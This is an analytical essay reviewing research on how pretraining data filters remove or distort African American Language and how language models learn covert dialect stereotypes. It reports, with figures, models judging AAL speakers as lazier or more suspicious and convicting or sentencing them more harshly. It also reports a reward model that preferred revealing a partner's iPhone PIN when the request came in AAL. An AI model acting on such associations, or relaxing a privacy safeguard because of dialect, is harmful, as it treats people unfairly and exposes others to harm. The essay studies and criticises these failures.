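A rating also depends on what the rater knows and believes. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that people were less likely to label an AAL tweet offensive if they knew what dialect it was in. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found that raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call AAL toxic and less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic. A filter trained on such raters' judgments could remove ordinary AAL and keep abuse of its speakers.

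Those studies concerned social media posts, but the chatbot experiments show that attitudes to AAL also vary among Black Americans. One participant told Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues that the AAL chatbot "sounds like they don't know how to speak proper English", and about eight comments called its language improper. This participant thought AAL wasn't good enough for a chatbot, whereas the person who raised the objection about non-Black programmers wanted to protect AAL from people who had no claim to it. Both might give the same text a 0 for appropriateness, and anyone who saw only the scores would think they agreed.

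Native speakers can rate the same text differently, perhaps because of their age, education or experience with chatbots. Finch and colleagues' evaluators, for example, were all university students, and the C4 annotators' training probably made them less likely than other speakers to consider AAL improper.

Automatic judges have this problem too. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models favored replies in White Mainstream English (WME) even when the user had written in African American Language (AAL). The models' choices also matched human preferences less well for AAL than for WME, by 4% on average.

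### From "unfit to generate" to "unfit to train on"

Deas and colleagues describe their question as whether a text is appropriate for a model to generate, "and therefore, appropriate to include in pretraining data". The annotators judged only whether the text was appropriate to generate. The researchers added the inference about pretraining data, and they need it to treat the 28.9% as a criticism of C4 as well as a judgment about chatbots.

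Read literally, the "therefore" in Deas and colleagues' argument means only that texts a model may write are suitable for training. It doesn't follow that texts no model should write are unsuitable. Even the literal version has exceptions. A birthday message in AAL would be fine for a model to write, but a developer might have scraped it from a family's page without permission. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAL without its speakers' consent can increase privacy risks.

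The best argument for training on some text that a model shouldn't generate is that the model still has to interpret such text. A user may paste in a message and ask whether it is racist, or swear while describing chest pain. A teacher may ask what is wrong with the grammar in a parody of Ebonics. A model that had never been trained on abuse, profanity or mock dialect would probably respond badly in all three cases. Poor interpretation already harms users. The 13 users in *Should AI Mimic People?* reported that writing tools didn't recognize common names and expressions from Black communities, and they found the corrections hurtful and alienating.

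The main counterargument is that pretraining doesn't teach a model to recognize such text without also teaching it to imitate it. A model trained on an unlabeled parody learns to predict the next joke, so it can also write one. Developers can discourage such output in later training, but they are then suppressing an ability the model already has.

Context can change what the model learns. A scholarly article that quotes a parody also explains how the parody demeans people, so the model learns to follow such a quotation with criticism. On a humor page, more jokes follow the same words. A corpus could therefore include articles that quote mockery but leave out most of the pages the mockery came from. Researchers would need experiments to find out how much toxic text a model can learn from without reproducing it.

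The argument that text unsuitable for a model to generate is also unsuitable for training is most convincing for false grammar. A page full of sentences like "I be looking at your account right now" gives the model bad evidence about AAL and teaches it little else of value. Mock dialect has some use in teaching a model to recognize it, but a small labeled collection would serve that purpose better than thousands of scraped pages. The argument is weak for swearing, because removing every text that contains it would also remove many ordinary conversations. The argument is stronger for violence and sex than for swearing, but weaker than for false grammar, since a threat and a news report about a shooting may share most of their vocabulary.

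Text that a chatbot has no standing to generate can still be fit to train on. Suppose all speakers of African American Language (AAL) agreed that no company's chatbot should ever use it. If that made AAL text unfit for training, developers would have to delete all of it, including sincere interviews with native speakers, and the chatbot would understand those speakers even less. Deas and colleagues clearly don't want this. Their ethics statement cites both chatbot experiments and acknowledges a conflict between building technology that understands AAL and building technology that writes it. They also recommend that developers involve AAL speakers in choosing sources that represent everyday AAL.

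Future annotators could judge separately whether a model should write a text and whether it should learn from that text. If they also chose a reason for each objection, developers could correct for swearing without treating it as evidence of mockery.

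## What data filters remove and what they leave in

Developers must decide which pages to keep in a corpus, though it is disputed whether text that a model shouldn't write is also unfit for training. They have billions of pages to sort, so they leave nearly all of these decisions to software. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on language models and grouped the filtering methods into eight kinds. Three of these are based on a page's wording: lists of forbidden words, toxicity classifiers, and quality scorers, which give higher scores to pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia.

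Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on web pages from 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one would remove. C4's word list removed 1.6–4.2% of the mentions, depending on the people's gender and origin. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%, while two quality scorers removed 11–45%. The test didn't cover dialect, but it suggests that quality scoring changes a corpus far more than removing offensive text does. Outsiders can rarely check this, because many developers no longer publish their filters. In its report on the Gemma models, Google wrote only that it had used heuristics and classifiers to filter out harmful or low-quality content.

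### C4's block list

C4's builders removed every page that contained any word from a public file called "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Its compilers had made the list to keep a search engine from suggesting such words in autocomplete, where wrongly blocking a word does almost no harm. The list includes "sex" as well as slurs, among them a form of the n-word that many Black Americans use with friends.

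*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the 2021 audit of C4, gave the first figures for how the list affects different kinds of English.

| Label from the demographic-alignment classifier | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American Language (AAL) | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Filtering was nearly seven times as likely to remove a page labeled AAL as a white-aligned page. Later counts by Deas and colleagues imply a slightly lower removal rate for AAL, 37%.

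The audit sorted 100,000 of the removed pages, in all kinds of English, into 50 clusters by topic. The largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the pages. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

The 42% probably overstates the risk to ordinary AAL. The classifier identifies dialect by vocabulary, so a listed word in a rap lyric may cause both the page's AAL label and its removal. But the list did remove real AAL. The native speakers who read samples for Deas and colleagues found AAL more often in the removed pages than in the remaining ones. They also judged fewer of the remaining texts stereotypical, so the list partly did what its users wanted.

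A block list removes a page that contains even one listed word, so longer pages are more likely to be removed. If someone uses a listed word once in every 2,000 words on average, a 200-word post has about a 10% chance of removal, and a 10,000-word interview transcript has a more than 99% chance. Block lists are therefore especially likely to remove long records of everyday speech.

C4's other rules may also remove casual writing. They delete any line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark and any page that a language detector rates as less than 99% likely to be English. Both versions of C4 use these rules, so comparing the versions doesn't show how much AAL the rules remove.

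### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier gives words learned weights instead of matching them against a fixed list. People rate a large set of comments, and a training program learns which words are typical of the comments they called toxic. Dolma's developers used fastText, a fast, simple type of classifier that combines evidence from all the words in a text into one score. Unlike a list, such a classifier can learn that "sex" is often harmless.

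However, the weights also reflect the raters' mistakes, including any misreading of friendly AAL as hostile. *How AI Fails* cites several studies in which toxicity classifiers flagged AAL more often than mainstream English. Developers seldom test for this before filtering a corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier name Dolma's developers as an exception because they tested their classifier on several dialects of English.

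### Quality scorers

To build a quality scorer, developers usually choose a set of reference texts as examples of good writing and a random set of web pages as examples of ordinary writing. They train the scorer to tell the two sets apart, then keep the pages it scores as most like the reference texts, so nobody has to judge pages individually.

The filter for The Pile uses OpenWebText as its reference, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and that received at least three upvotes. According to the published counts, 250,000 documents from OpenWebText would include about 25 in AAL, compared with about 450 in the same number from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool of web text. AAL would be about 18 times as common in the RedPajama-v2 pages, so a scorer trained on these two sets would probably learn to treat AAL vocabulary as a sign of low quality, even though no one had specified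 that rule.

A filter that uses Wikipedia as its model of good writing is even narrower. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), such a filter mainly keeps Standard American English in the third person, with a neutral tone and clear declarative sentences. Informal first-person writing, such as a diary entry, fails that standard in any dialect, but much of everyday AAL takes this form, so the filter removes a larger share of the little AAL text available.

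Other scorers use a language model's ratings instead of comparing pages with a reference collection. FineWeb-Edu's scorer was trained on a model's ratings of educational value, and AskLLM prompts a model to rate each page. The scores therefore depend on what kinds of writing the model rates highly.

Some filters also use cruder rules to judge quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes one that keeps a page only if words from a list of eight appear at least twice in total: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Almost any English paragraph passes. But the 60 or so words that Deas and colleagues quote from the parody review of a Ludacris CD contain only one of the eight, "of", because the reviewer wrote "da" and "wit". The passage about boiling roots for a tonic, probably the words of a real speaker, also contains only one, so either passage would fail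 if it were the whole page. A rule like this can't distinguish a parodist's spelling from a transcriber's, although text by an AAL speaker who uses standard spelling would easily pass.

### The experiment with 16 filters

Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including a language identifier, two classifiers for toxic or sexual text, and various quality scorers. They took texts from RedPajama-v2 that the demographic-alignment classifier had scored at least 0.8 for AAL, and an equal number that it had scored at least 0.8 for white-aligned English. They put the filters' outputs on a common scale, where a higher score meant a filter was more likely to keep the text.

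Thirteen of the 16 filters gave AAL texts a lower average score than White Mainstream English (WME) texts. The chart marks only nine of the 16 differences as statistically significant. With about 235,000 AAL texts, a difference that isn't significant is probably very small, so the count of 13 makes the pattern look more uniform than it is.

A bigger problem is that many texts in the AAL set may not be AAL. In C4, fewer than a third of the texts with such high scores had AAL features, and many of the rest were lists of rappers or strings of search terms. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, some filters may have rightly given the AAL set low scores because it was full of junk. The experiment shows how filters treat pages that researchers commonly label AAL, but it is weaker evidence of how they treat pages that AAL speakers wrote.

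Two of the three exceptions were scorers that use Wikipedia as a reference, which seems to contradict the argument that Wikipedia-based filters remove dialect. Deas and colleagues don't explain the result. Wikipedia has many discographies and lists of performers, so these scorers may have favored the lists of rappers. At least three other filters in the test were also trained on Wikipedia, alone or with other sources, and did not favor AAL, so using Wikipedia evidently doesn't protect AAL in general.

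Deas and colleagues compared average scores without applying cut-offs, so their results don't show how many pages each filter would remove. The effect of a gap in scores depends on the cut-off. Suppose AAL pages score half a standard deviation lower than WME pages, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. A cut-off that keeps the top half of WME pages would keep 31% of AAL pages, while one that keeps only the top tenth of WME pages would keep less than 4% of AAL pages.

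The second part of the experiment avoided the labeling problem by using AAL from known sources: 11,787 passages from the CORAAL interviews, 10,000 hip hop songs and 50,000 tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters favored the interviews over both other sources, and 12 favored tweets over lyrics. The first result is encouraging because the interviews are closest to everyday speech.

However, the filters may have been responding to spelling. CORAAL's transcribers write mostly standard spelling, whereas tweets and lyrics contain many nonstandard spellings. Length may matter too, since the songs were on average more than 20 times as long as the tweets. The researchers didn't include interviews with WME speakers, so it is unknown whether the filters would treat the two groups' speech alike. Whatever the reason, keeping more of the interviews helps little because the web contains so few of them. Deas and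 colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may affect AAL's representation in a corpus more than the filters do.

### Which grammar survives

The block list also changes the mix of AAL grammar in C4. Deas and colleagues used CGEdit, the program that detects AAL constructions, to compare the AAL documents in the corpus with and without the list. Every construction was less frequent after filtering. Zero copula, as in "he running", was the most common construction without the block list. With the list, it was much less frequent, and a construction found in questions was the most common.

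A word list can't detect a missing verb, so zero copula must have been especially common on pages that contained listed words. Deas and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that filtering may affect speakers differently by region or class, which influence how they use these features. Genre could produce the same pattern, because song lyrics and joking between friends combine casual grammar with swearing.

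Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered version is exposed to less of a construction that is among the most common in everyday AAL. Adding more pages filtered with the same list wouldn't correct this. The mix of constructions also varies between corpora. "Done" marking a completed action, as in "he done left", is common among the AAL documents in OpenWebText but not in the other corpora.

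### Three texts and three filters

The table shows how the filters would treat a harmless text, a text with hidden profanity, and a text that mocks AAL. The first example is invented, the second is from C4.en, and the third is from the parody of Socrates' defense speech. The outcomes for the block list follow from its rule, while the others are estimates.

| Text | Block list | Toxicity classifier | Quality scorer |
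|---|---|---|---|
| "My mama ain't never talked to us about sex, so I be telling my girls everything" | Removes it | Probably keeps it | Probably removes it |
| "Been ****in wit jack and the mob for the longest" | Keeps it | Could do either | Probably removes it |
| "O dudes o' Athens", with "ya' gots felt" and "Ah know dat" | Keeps it | Probably keeps it | Could do either |

The mother's remark is grammatical AAL about a responsible decision, but the block list would remove the whole page because it contains the word "sex". A toxicity classifier would probably pass the remark because nothing in it is hostile, although "ain't" and "mama" might slightly raise its toxicity score. A scorer that rates encyclopedic prose highly would give the remark a low score because it is personal and informal.

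C4's blocklist missed a fan's comment about music because the writer had replaced most of a swear word with asterisks. It also missed a text that used the spelling "fuk." A toxicity classifier might recognize either form if it appeared in the classifier's training comments. Removing texts that contain these forms wouldn't necessarily improve the corpus, since the fan was only praising the music.

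The parody is the most demeaning of the three texts and has the best chance of passing all the filters. It contains no listed words and insults no one directly. Its strange spellings would lower its quality score, but it is long and keeps much of the vocabulary of a Plato translation. The ridicule depends on the contrast between voice and setting, which none of these filters checks for.

Larger tests have found both kinds of error, although they covered mentions of identity rather than dialect. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters, including C4's word list and Dolma's toxicity classifier, on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. One such sentence described the hostile reception of a Black woman who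 sang about sex in the early 1970s. The researchers chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the students might have agreed with the filters more often in a random sample.

The same study tested MD-Judge, a model that checks text for a wide range of harms. Among sentences that all four filters had passed, it flagged 2,948 as toxic or as harmful representations. These should be treated as only possibly harmful, because the students would also have kept 91.3% of the sentences flagged by MD-Judge and two similar models. But the students would have removed some sentences that every filter had missed, including one that they thought sexualized women on the basis of race.

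### Experiments with toxic training data

Developers filter out toxic text on the assumption that a model trained on less abuse will produce less of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on some 20 billion tokens of C4, then trained others on the same text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising the share of 4chan in steps up to 25%.

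The models trained with 4chan posts wrote more toxic text at first, but they were easier to correct. Li and colleagues tried several corrections, including a prompt asking for respectful answers and preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. They also tried steering, in which researchers find the patterns of internal activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text and push the model away from the toxic pattern as it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on Toxigen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups.

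| Training data | No correction | Prompt | Weak steering | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 38.9 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 29.1 | 16.3 | 27.5 |

With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data produced less than half as much toxicity as the one trained without it, and its ability to predict ordinary text was almost the same. The benefit was largest with about 10% 4chan data and shrank when the researchers added more. Adding 4chan data helped very little with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, where the scores were 39.3 for C4 only and 37.6 with 10% 4chan.

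Li and colleagues explain the result in terms of entanglement between concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in the same limited space, so some directions overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In a toy model, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. A model trained on little abusive text may therefore represent toxicity poorly, and steering it away from toxicity may disturb unrelated abilities.

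Li and colleagues' result doesn't justify leaving mock dialect in a corpus. Posts on 4chan are often openly hostile, but a parody of Ebonics may contain no hostile words, so a general correction for toxicity might not affect it. The study also didn't test AAL. It measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic classifier, so a model could in principle improve its score by avoiding dialect that the classifier rates as toxic.

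Entanglement could make such avoidance more likely. If most of the AAL in a corpus appears beside profanity, the model may represent the dialect and toxicity in overlapping ways, and steering away from one would suppress the other. By the same reasoning, adding more ordinary AAL to the corpus should help the model separate the two. Researchers could test this by training matched models with different amounts of interview text, but nobody appears to have done so.

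### Stricter filters, labels and rewriting

Stricter filtering takes little effort and would remove some demeaning pages, but it would also remove more ordinary AAL, especially if developers keep only the highest-scoring pages. It can also weaken the model. Li and colleagues cite Longpre and colleagues (2023), who found that removing toxic text made models worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions.

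Looser filtering may harm models less than developers fear. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared standard filters with relaxed ones, including some without the English-language and common-word rules, and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. This is good reason to doubt that every strict filter is needed. But low-quality text could still harm a small part of what a model learns without reducing its general ability, so a model that does well on science questions could still have learned its AAL from parodies.

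Developers can also keep doubtful text and label it. Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) proposed labeling each training text with either a toxicity score or a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. Users then begin their prompts with the label for harmless text. Li and colleagues tried both methods on models trained on C4. Toxicity on Toxigen fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with score labels and 19.0 with sentence labels. On a second set of prompts, it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1, respectively, and both models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

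Toxicity labels from an automatic classifier have a serious flaw for AAL. If the classifier rates harmless AAL as toxic, a model trained with those labels learns that harmless text does not contain AAL, so a label meant to prevent abuse would suppress the dialect.

Labeling each text by source, such as "song lyrics", "advertisement" or "interview", would avoid judging the dialect and would supply the genre information that Deas and colleagues found missing from pretraining. Developers would need a reliable way to assign the labels, though. Deas and colleagues could identify the kind of website for only about 5% of C4's AAL documents, so a program would have to infer the genre of the rest, and it might well confuse a sincere forum post with an imitation.

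A third option is for developers to have a language model rewrite pages to remove swearing or correct invented grammar. This seems technically feasible. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the researchers had a model translate 17,495 AAL sentences into standard English and had to discard only 16 results, ten because a safety filter had blocked the request. When they translated sentences back into AAL, most scored about 0.95 or higher out of 1 for similarity to the originals.

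That measure mainly checks whether the meaning is similar, so a sentence could score well even if rewriting removed a grammatical feature or added a false one. Models also tend to favor mainstream English, so they edit AAL poorly. Nor can rewriting make a parody sincere. Changing "gots felt" to grammatical AAL would still leave Socrates as an object of ridicule, and the better grammar would make the parody more convincing. Rewriting is more promising for small repairs to sincere text, such as replacing a slur that would otherwise get the page filtered out.

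### Speech transcripts and consent

Adding good AAL text avoids most of these problems, but collecting enough of it would be expensive. To make up 1% of a corpus the size of C4, developers would need about 1.6 billion tokens, more than 4,000 times as many as the 48 CORAAL interviews that De Timmerman and colleagues used contain. At 10,000 tokens an hour, that would be over 150,000 hours of recorded talk.

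Developers don't have to reach 1%, and they can repeat a small collection several times or use it late in training, when a model has already learned general English. But a few hundred interviews would cover a narrow range of situations, because people talk differently to an interviewer than to a sister or a chatbot. Transcripts would also lack the spellings that AAL speakers use in text messages, so a model would still need some written AAL to understand those spellings.

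Getting permission to use text is another difficulty. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents an eight-terabyte corpus made entirely of public-domain and openly licensed text, which shows that developers can collect text on a large scale without ignoring copyright. Its developers set an extremely low quality cut-off for web pages, so their filter probably removed less informal writing than a strict one would have.

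A license gives the copyright holder's permission, but the copyright holder may not be the person whose speech is on the page. Public-domain books are mostly old, and many white authors of the nineteenth century wrote Black characters' speech in eye dialect, so a corpus that complies with every license can still contain caricature. For one of the 16 filters, modeled on Google's PaLM, Deas and colleagues took some of the examples of good writing from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly public-domain books. The AAL that this filter accepts most readily may therefore be literary imitation too.

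Deas and colleagues recommend that AAL speakers help choose the sources, especially for models intended for medicine or law, where those speakers already face worse treatment. They also suggest including AAL in the benchmarks that developers use to choose their training data, because otherwise a filter can remove AAL without lowering the benchmark scores.

Stranisci and Hardmeier describe how the team behind the ROOTS corpus, which was used to train the BLOOM model, held hackathons with communities of language-technology researchers to draw up a list of websites to crawl. AAL speakers could choose forums, newspapers or oral history collections in the same way, and they would be better than a classifier at identifying which pages are jokes. They would also disagree about some sources, as the three annotators did about stereotyping, so a project would need a rule for settling those disagreements.

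Speakers of AAL could also help with the filters. Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers consult the groups concerned, test filters on material those groups supply, and publish how often each filter flags text about them. Testing needs far less text than training. A few thousand approved passages in AAL would be enough to show whether a quality scorer rejects ordinary messages. If it does, developers could lower its cut-off or choose another filter.

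Conversations with chatbots would most closely match how AAL speakers write to a model, but they are private. AFRO American Newspapers' *Introducing Aisha* (2026) describes a chatbot that draws on curated Black news sources, launched in June 2026 by the Black-owned nonprofit Onyx Impact. Onyx Impact doesn't train the system on users' conversations. A developer who wanted such conversations for a corpus would have to ask for them, and could let people remove names, choose which messages to share and withdraw them before training begins. Withdrawing them afterward would be much harder, since deleting a message from a corpus doesn't remove what a finished model has learned from it.

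## How a model picks up stereotypes from dialect text

During pretraining, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training program adjusts the model to make the token that really came next more likely. For a text of n tokens, these adjustments reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token i | all the tokens before it)

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose "late" follows a certain phrase 30% of the time. If the model gives "late" a probability of p, the average loss at that point (treating all other tokens as one outcome) is −[0.3 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p)], which is smallest when p = 0.3.

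The formula does not depend on whether a text is true or sincere. Features of African American Language (AAL) serve as context like any other words, so they raise the probability the model assigns to whatever usually accompanied them in the corpus.

### A toy calculation

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 dialect texts, a quarter are mock dialect, and one respelling is five times as common in the mock texts as in the sincere ones.

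| | Mock | Sincere | Share that is mock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dialect texts | 250 | 750 | 25% |
| Texts with the respelling | 125 | 75 | 62.5% |

The respelling raises the chance that a text is mock from 25% to 62.5%, so a model that fits this corpus will continue such a text mostly the way mock texts do. If an insulting description of the speaker comes next in 8% of mock texts and 1% of sincere ones, its probability rises from 2.75% for dialect texts in general to about 5.4% after the respelling. The model can produce this result by matching frequencies, without a concept of mockery.

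Further cues change the estimate. A second respelling with the same ratio, if it occurs independently of the first, would raise the chance of a mock text from 62.5% to 89%. If the second cue were instead a construction five times as common in sincere texts, the chance would fall back to 25%. Tripling the number of sincere texts would lower the original 62.5% to 36%, even with all the parodies still in the data.

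The model predicts from the text alone, so a native speaker who uses the respelling gets the same continuation as a parodist unless other words in the text make a different one more likely.

### Writing the dialect and judging its speakers

From dialect text, a model can learn how to write the dialect and also form associations with the people who use it. These associations are patterns in the model's probabilities, with certain descriptions, jobs or verdicts becoming more likely after a passage of AAL, though researchers often call them beliefs or attitudes.

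Models still predict AAL less well than White Mainstream English (WME). *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compares nine base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on the same reasoning problems written in both varieties. The average loss was about 0.56 higher for AAL, so the models typically gave the correct next token 57% of the probability they gave it in WME.

The models' internal activity also encodes the dialect of the text. A simple classifier given only this activity, from just before a model's answer, identified the dialect at least 99% of the time. The information is therefore available when a model judges a speaker, though this doesn't prove that the model uses it.

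A model that predicts AAL better doesn't necessarily judge AAL speakers more fairly. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among the older models tested, the larger ones predicted AAL better than the smaller ones but associated its speakers more strongly with negative stereotypes.

### Matched guise probing

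Sociolinguists have long measured attitudes to dialects by playing recordings of the same message in different varieties and asking listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this "matched guise" technique to language models. They put a text into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its WME version began "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race.

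For each adjective x, the method compares the two versions:

score(x) = average over all pairs of log [P(x | AAL version) / P(x | WME version)]

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAL. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.4% after the AAL version and 0.2% after the WME version, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69.

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 AAL tweets paired with WME translations, as well as unpaired tweets, and got similar results from both. They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives came from studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits they considered typical of ethnic groups. The table shows the strongest associations for people and for three of the models, as listed in the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and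 criminality* (2024).

| Source | African Americans, when named | Speakers of AAL, race not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| People in 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid | not asked |
| People in 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive | not asked |
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| T5 | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy |
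| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Hofmann and colleagues call the stereotypes in the middle column overt and those in the right-hand column covert. The covert ones were more negative than any recorded in the human studies.

The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models tended to match AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted AAL speakers 68.7% of the time and WME speakers 62.1% of the time. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for AAL speakers and 22.8% for WME speakers. These gaps show that the associations can carry over from adjectives to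 decisions.

The researchers tested eight AAL features separately, including habitual "be", zero copula and "finna". Each one evoked the stereotypes, and texts with more features evoked them more strongly. The main results come from the 2,019 tweets, which earlier researchers had selected for extremely high AAL scores. Such tweets rely heavily on slang and respelling, so the effect may be smaller for someone who uses AAL grammar in standard spelling.

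### What newer models show

Those models are all several generations old, but studies of later ones have found similar patterns. The most recent is by Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in four varieties: Standard American English, AAL, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They had ten open-weight models judge the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate, and collected more than half a million scores for words such as "reliable" and "shady". They found that models can associate different varieties with different stereotypes.

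The Nigerian varieties help separate the effects of race and prestige, which a comparison of AAL with WME alone can't do. Nigerian Standard English is a formal variety whose speakers are mostly Black, while Nigerian Pidgin is much less prestigious. A model that judged speakers only by prestige should treat the two very differently, while one that reacted only to signs that a speaker is Black should give both lower ratings.

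Several studies have found dialect bias in models' plain answers, though ordinary tests miss it if they never vary the dialect. Abdullah therefore goes too far in an interview with Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, by saying that ordinary testing of outputs won't catch this bias because it lies in word probabilities and not in the finished text.

Emotion classifiers show a related problem. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested them on tweets from Los Angeles. Three African American speakers of AAL labeled the emotions in tweets that had many AAL features, while a larger group that included outsiders labeled the rest. Among tweets in which the annotators saw no anger, SpanEmo, a popular classifier, detected anger in 25% of those in mainstream English and 60% of those in AAL. The difference in annotators probably doesn't explain the gap, because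 the AAL speakers generally perceived more emotion than the outsiders did, which should have led to fewer false alarms.

Swearing seems to be part of the cause. AAL features that use profanity influenced the classifiers and the outside annotators more than they influenced the AAL speakers. In "I divorced his ass", for instance, the last two words mean "him". Errors like these can distort results for whole neighborhoods, and the classifiers did predict more anger in areas with more African American residents.

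Chatbots make similar judgments when they rate text directly. All 19 models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, including GPT-5, were more likely to call a message angry if it was in AAL, and 16 rated AAL speakers as less intelligent. The gap in ratings of professional tone was larger, at 77 percentage points, but it is weaker evidence of a stereotype because many people would call AAL informal without thinking less of its speakers.

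A model's dialect bias can get worse when it compares texts directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the 2,019 tweet pairs on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet alone, they rated the WME versions as moderately more articulate, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. When DeepSeek-V3 was given both versions together, the gaps between its ratings grew by about half on average and became large for 11 of the 12 traits. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is using it in a way that is closer to the side-by-side test.

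It is less clear whether newer models are still fairer when the prompt makes identity explicit. Kondapally and colleagues found that labeling the dialect often increased bias in side-by-side comparisons, contrary to what the older results would suggest. One possible reason is that their labels named a dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans, and developers may have done more to prevent insults to a racial group than to a way of speaking. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that every model it tested associated African Americans with mostly unfavorable traits even when the prompt named them.

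### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers usually train a chatbot further on people's judgments of its answers. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favorability of the traits the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The average for traits they associated with AAL speakers hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

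The study of 19 models found a similar split in hiring. Every model rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, but rated AAL writers as less hireable. The study suggests that developers overcorrected the kind of bias that auditors look for most often. Auditors can easily check whether a model treats "Lakisha" and "Emily" alike, but few write the same application in two dialects.

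Training aimed specifically at dialect bias has helped only partly. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to give each AAL tweet the score it had given the WME version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two versions' scores narrowed for half of the traits but grew for several others. Results for side-by-side comparisons were mixed.

Later training can also introduce bias through reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), by Mire, Aysola and colleagues, tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers that software had translated into AAL. All 17 matched people's choices less well in AAL than in WME, and the difference was significant for 12. In one case, the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in WME, but in AAL ("What my partner iPhone PIN?") it gave the higher score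 to the answer that revealed the number.

All 17 reward models also scored the AAL translations below the WME originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The evidence from human-written text is much weaker. On 2,365 pairs, six reward models significantly preferred WME, nine preferred AAL, and two had no significant preference. Those pairs lacked the prompts that reward models normally receive, so the results may be less reliable. However, AAL speakers had rated the naturalness of one of the two translation methods at only 3 out of 5, so the reward models may have been penalizing awkward writing in the translations.

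*The Dialect Tax* supports this more cautious reading. The ten reward models it tested scored WME slightly higher for algorithm problems and AAL slightly higher for logic and planning. Single tokens found only in dialect texts scored higher than tokens found only in WME. Reward models therefore score AAL inconsistently, and the claim that they generally score it lower is based mostly on machine translations.

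A reward model that favors WME would discourage a chatbot from replying in AAL, but it wouldn't necessarily teach the chatbot stereotypes, such as that AAL speakers are lazy.

### Other sources of the same stereotypes

Mock dialect is a plausible source of the covert stereotypes, and Hofmann and colleagues call it a drastic example of the prejudice in pretraining text. They didn't test whether mock dialect caused their results, and several other kinds of text could have had the same effect.

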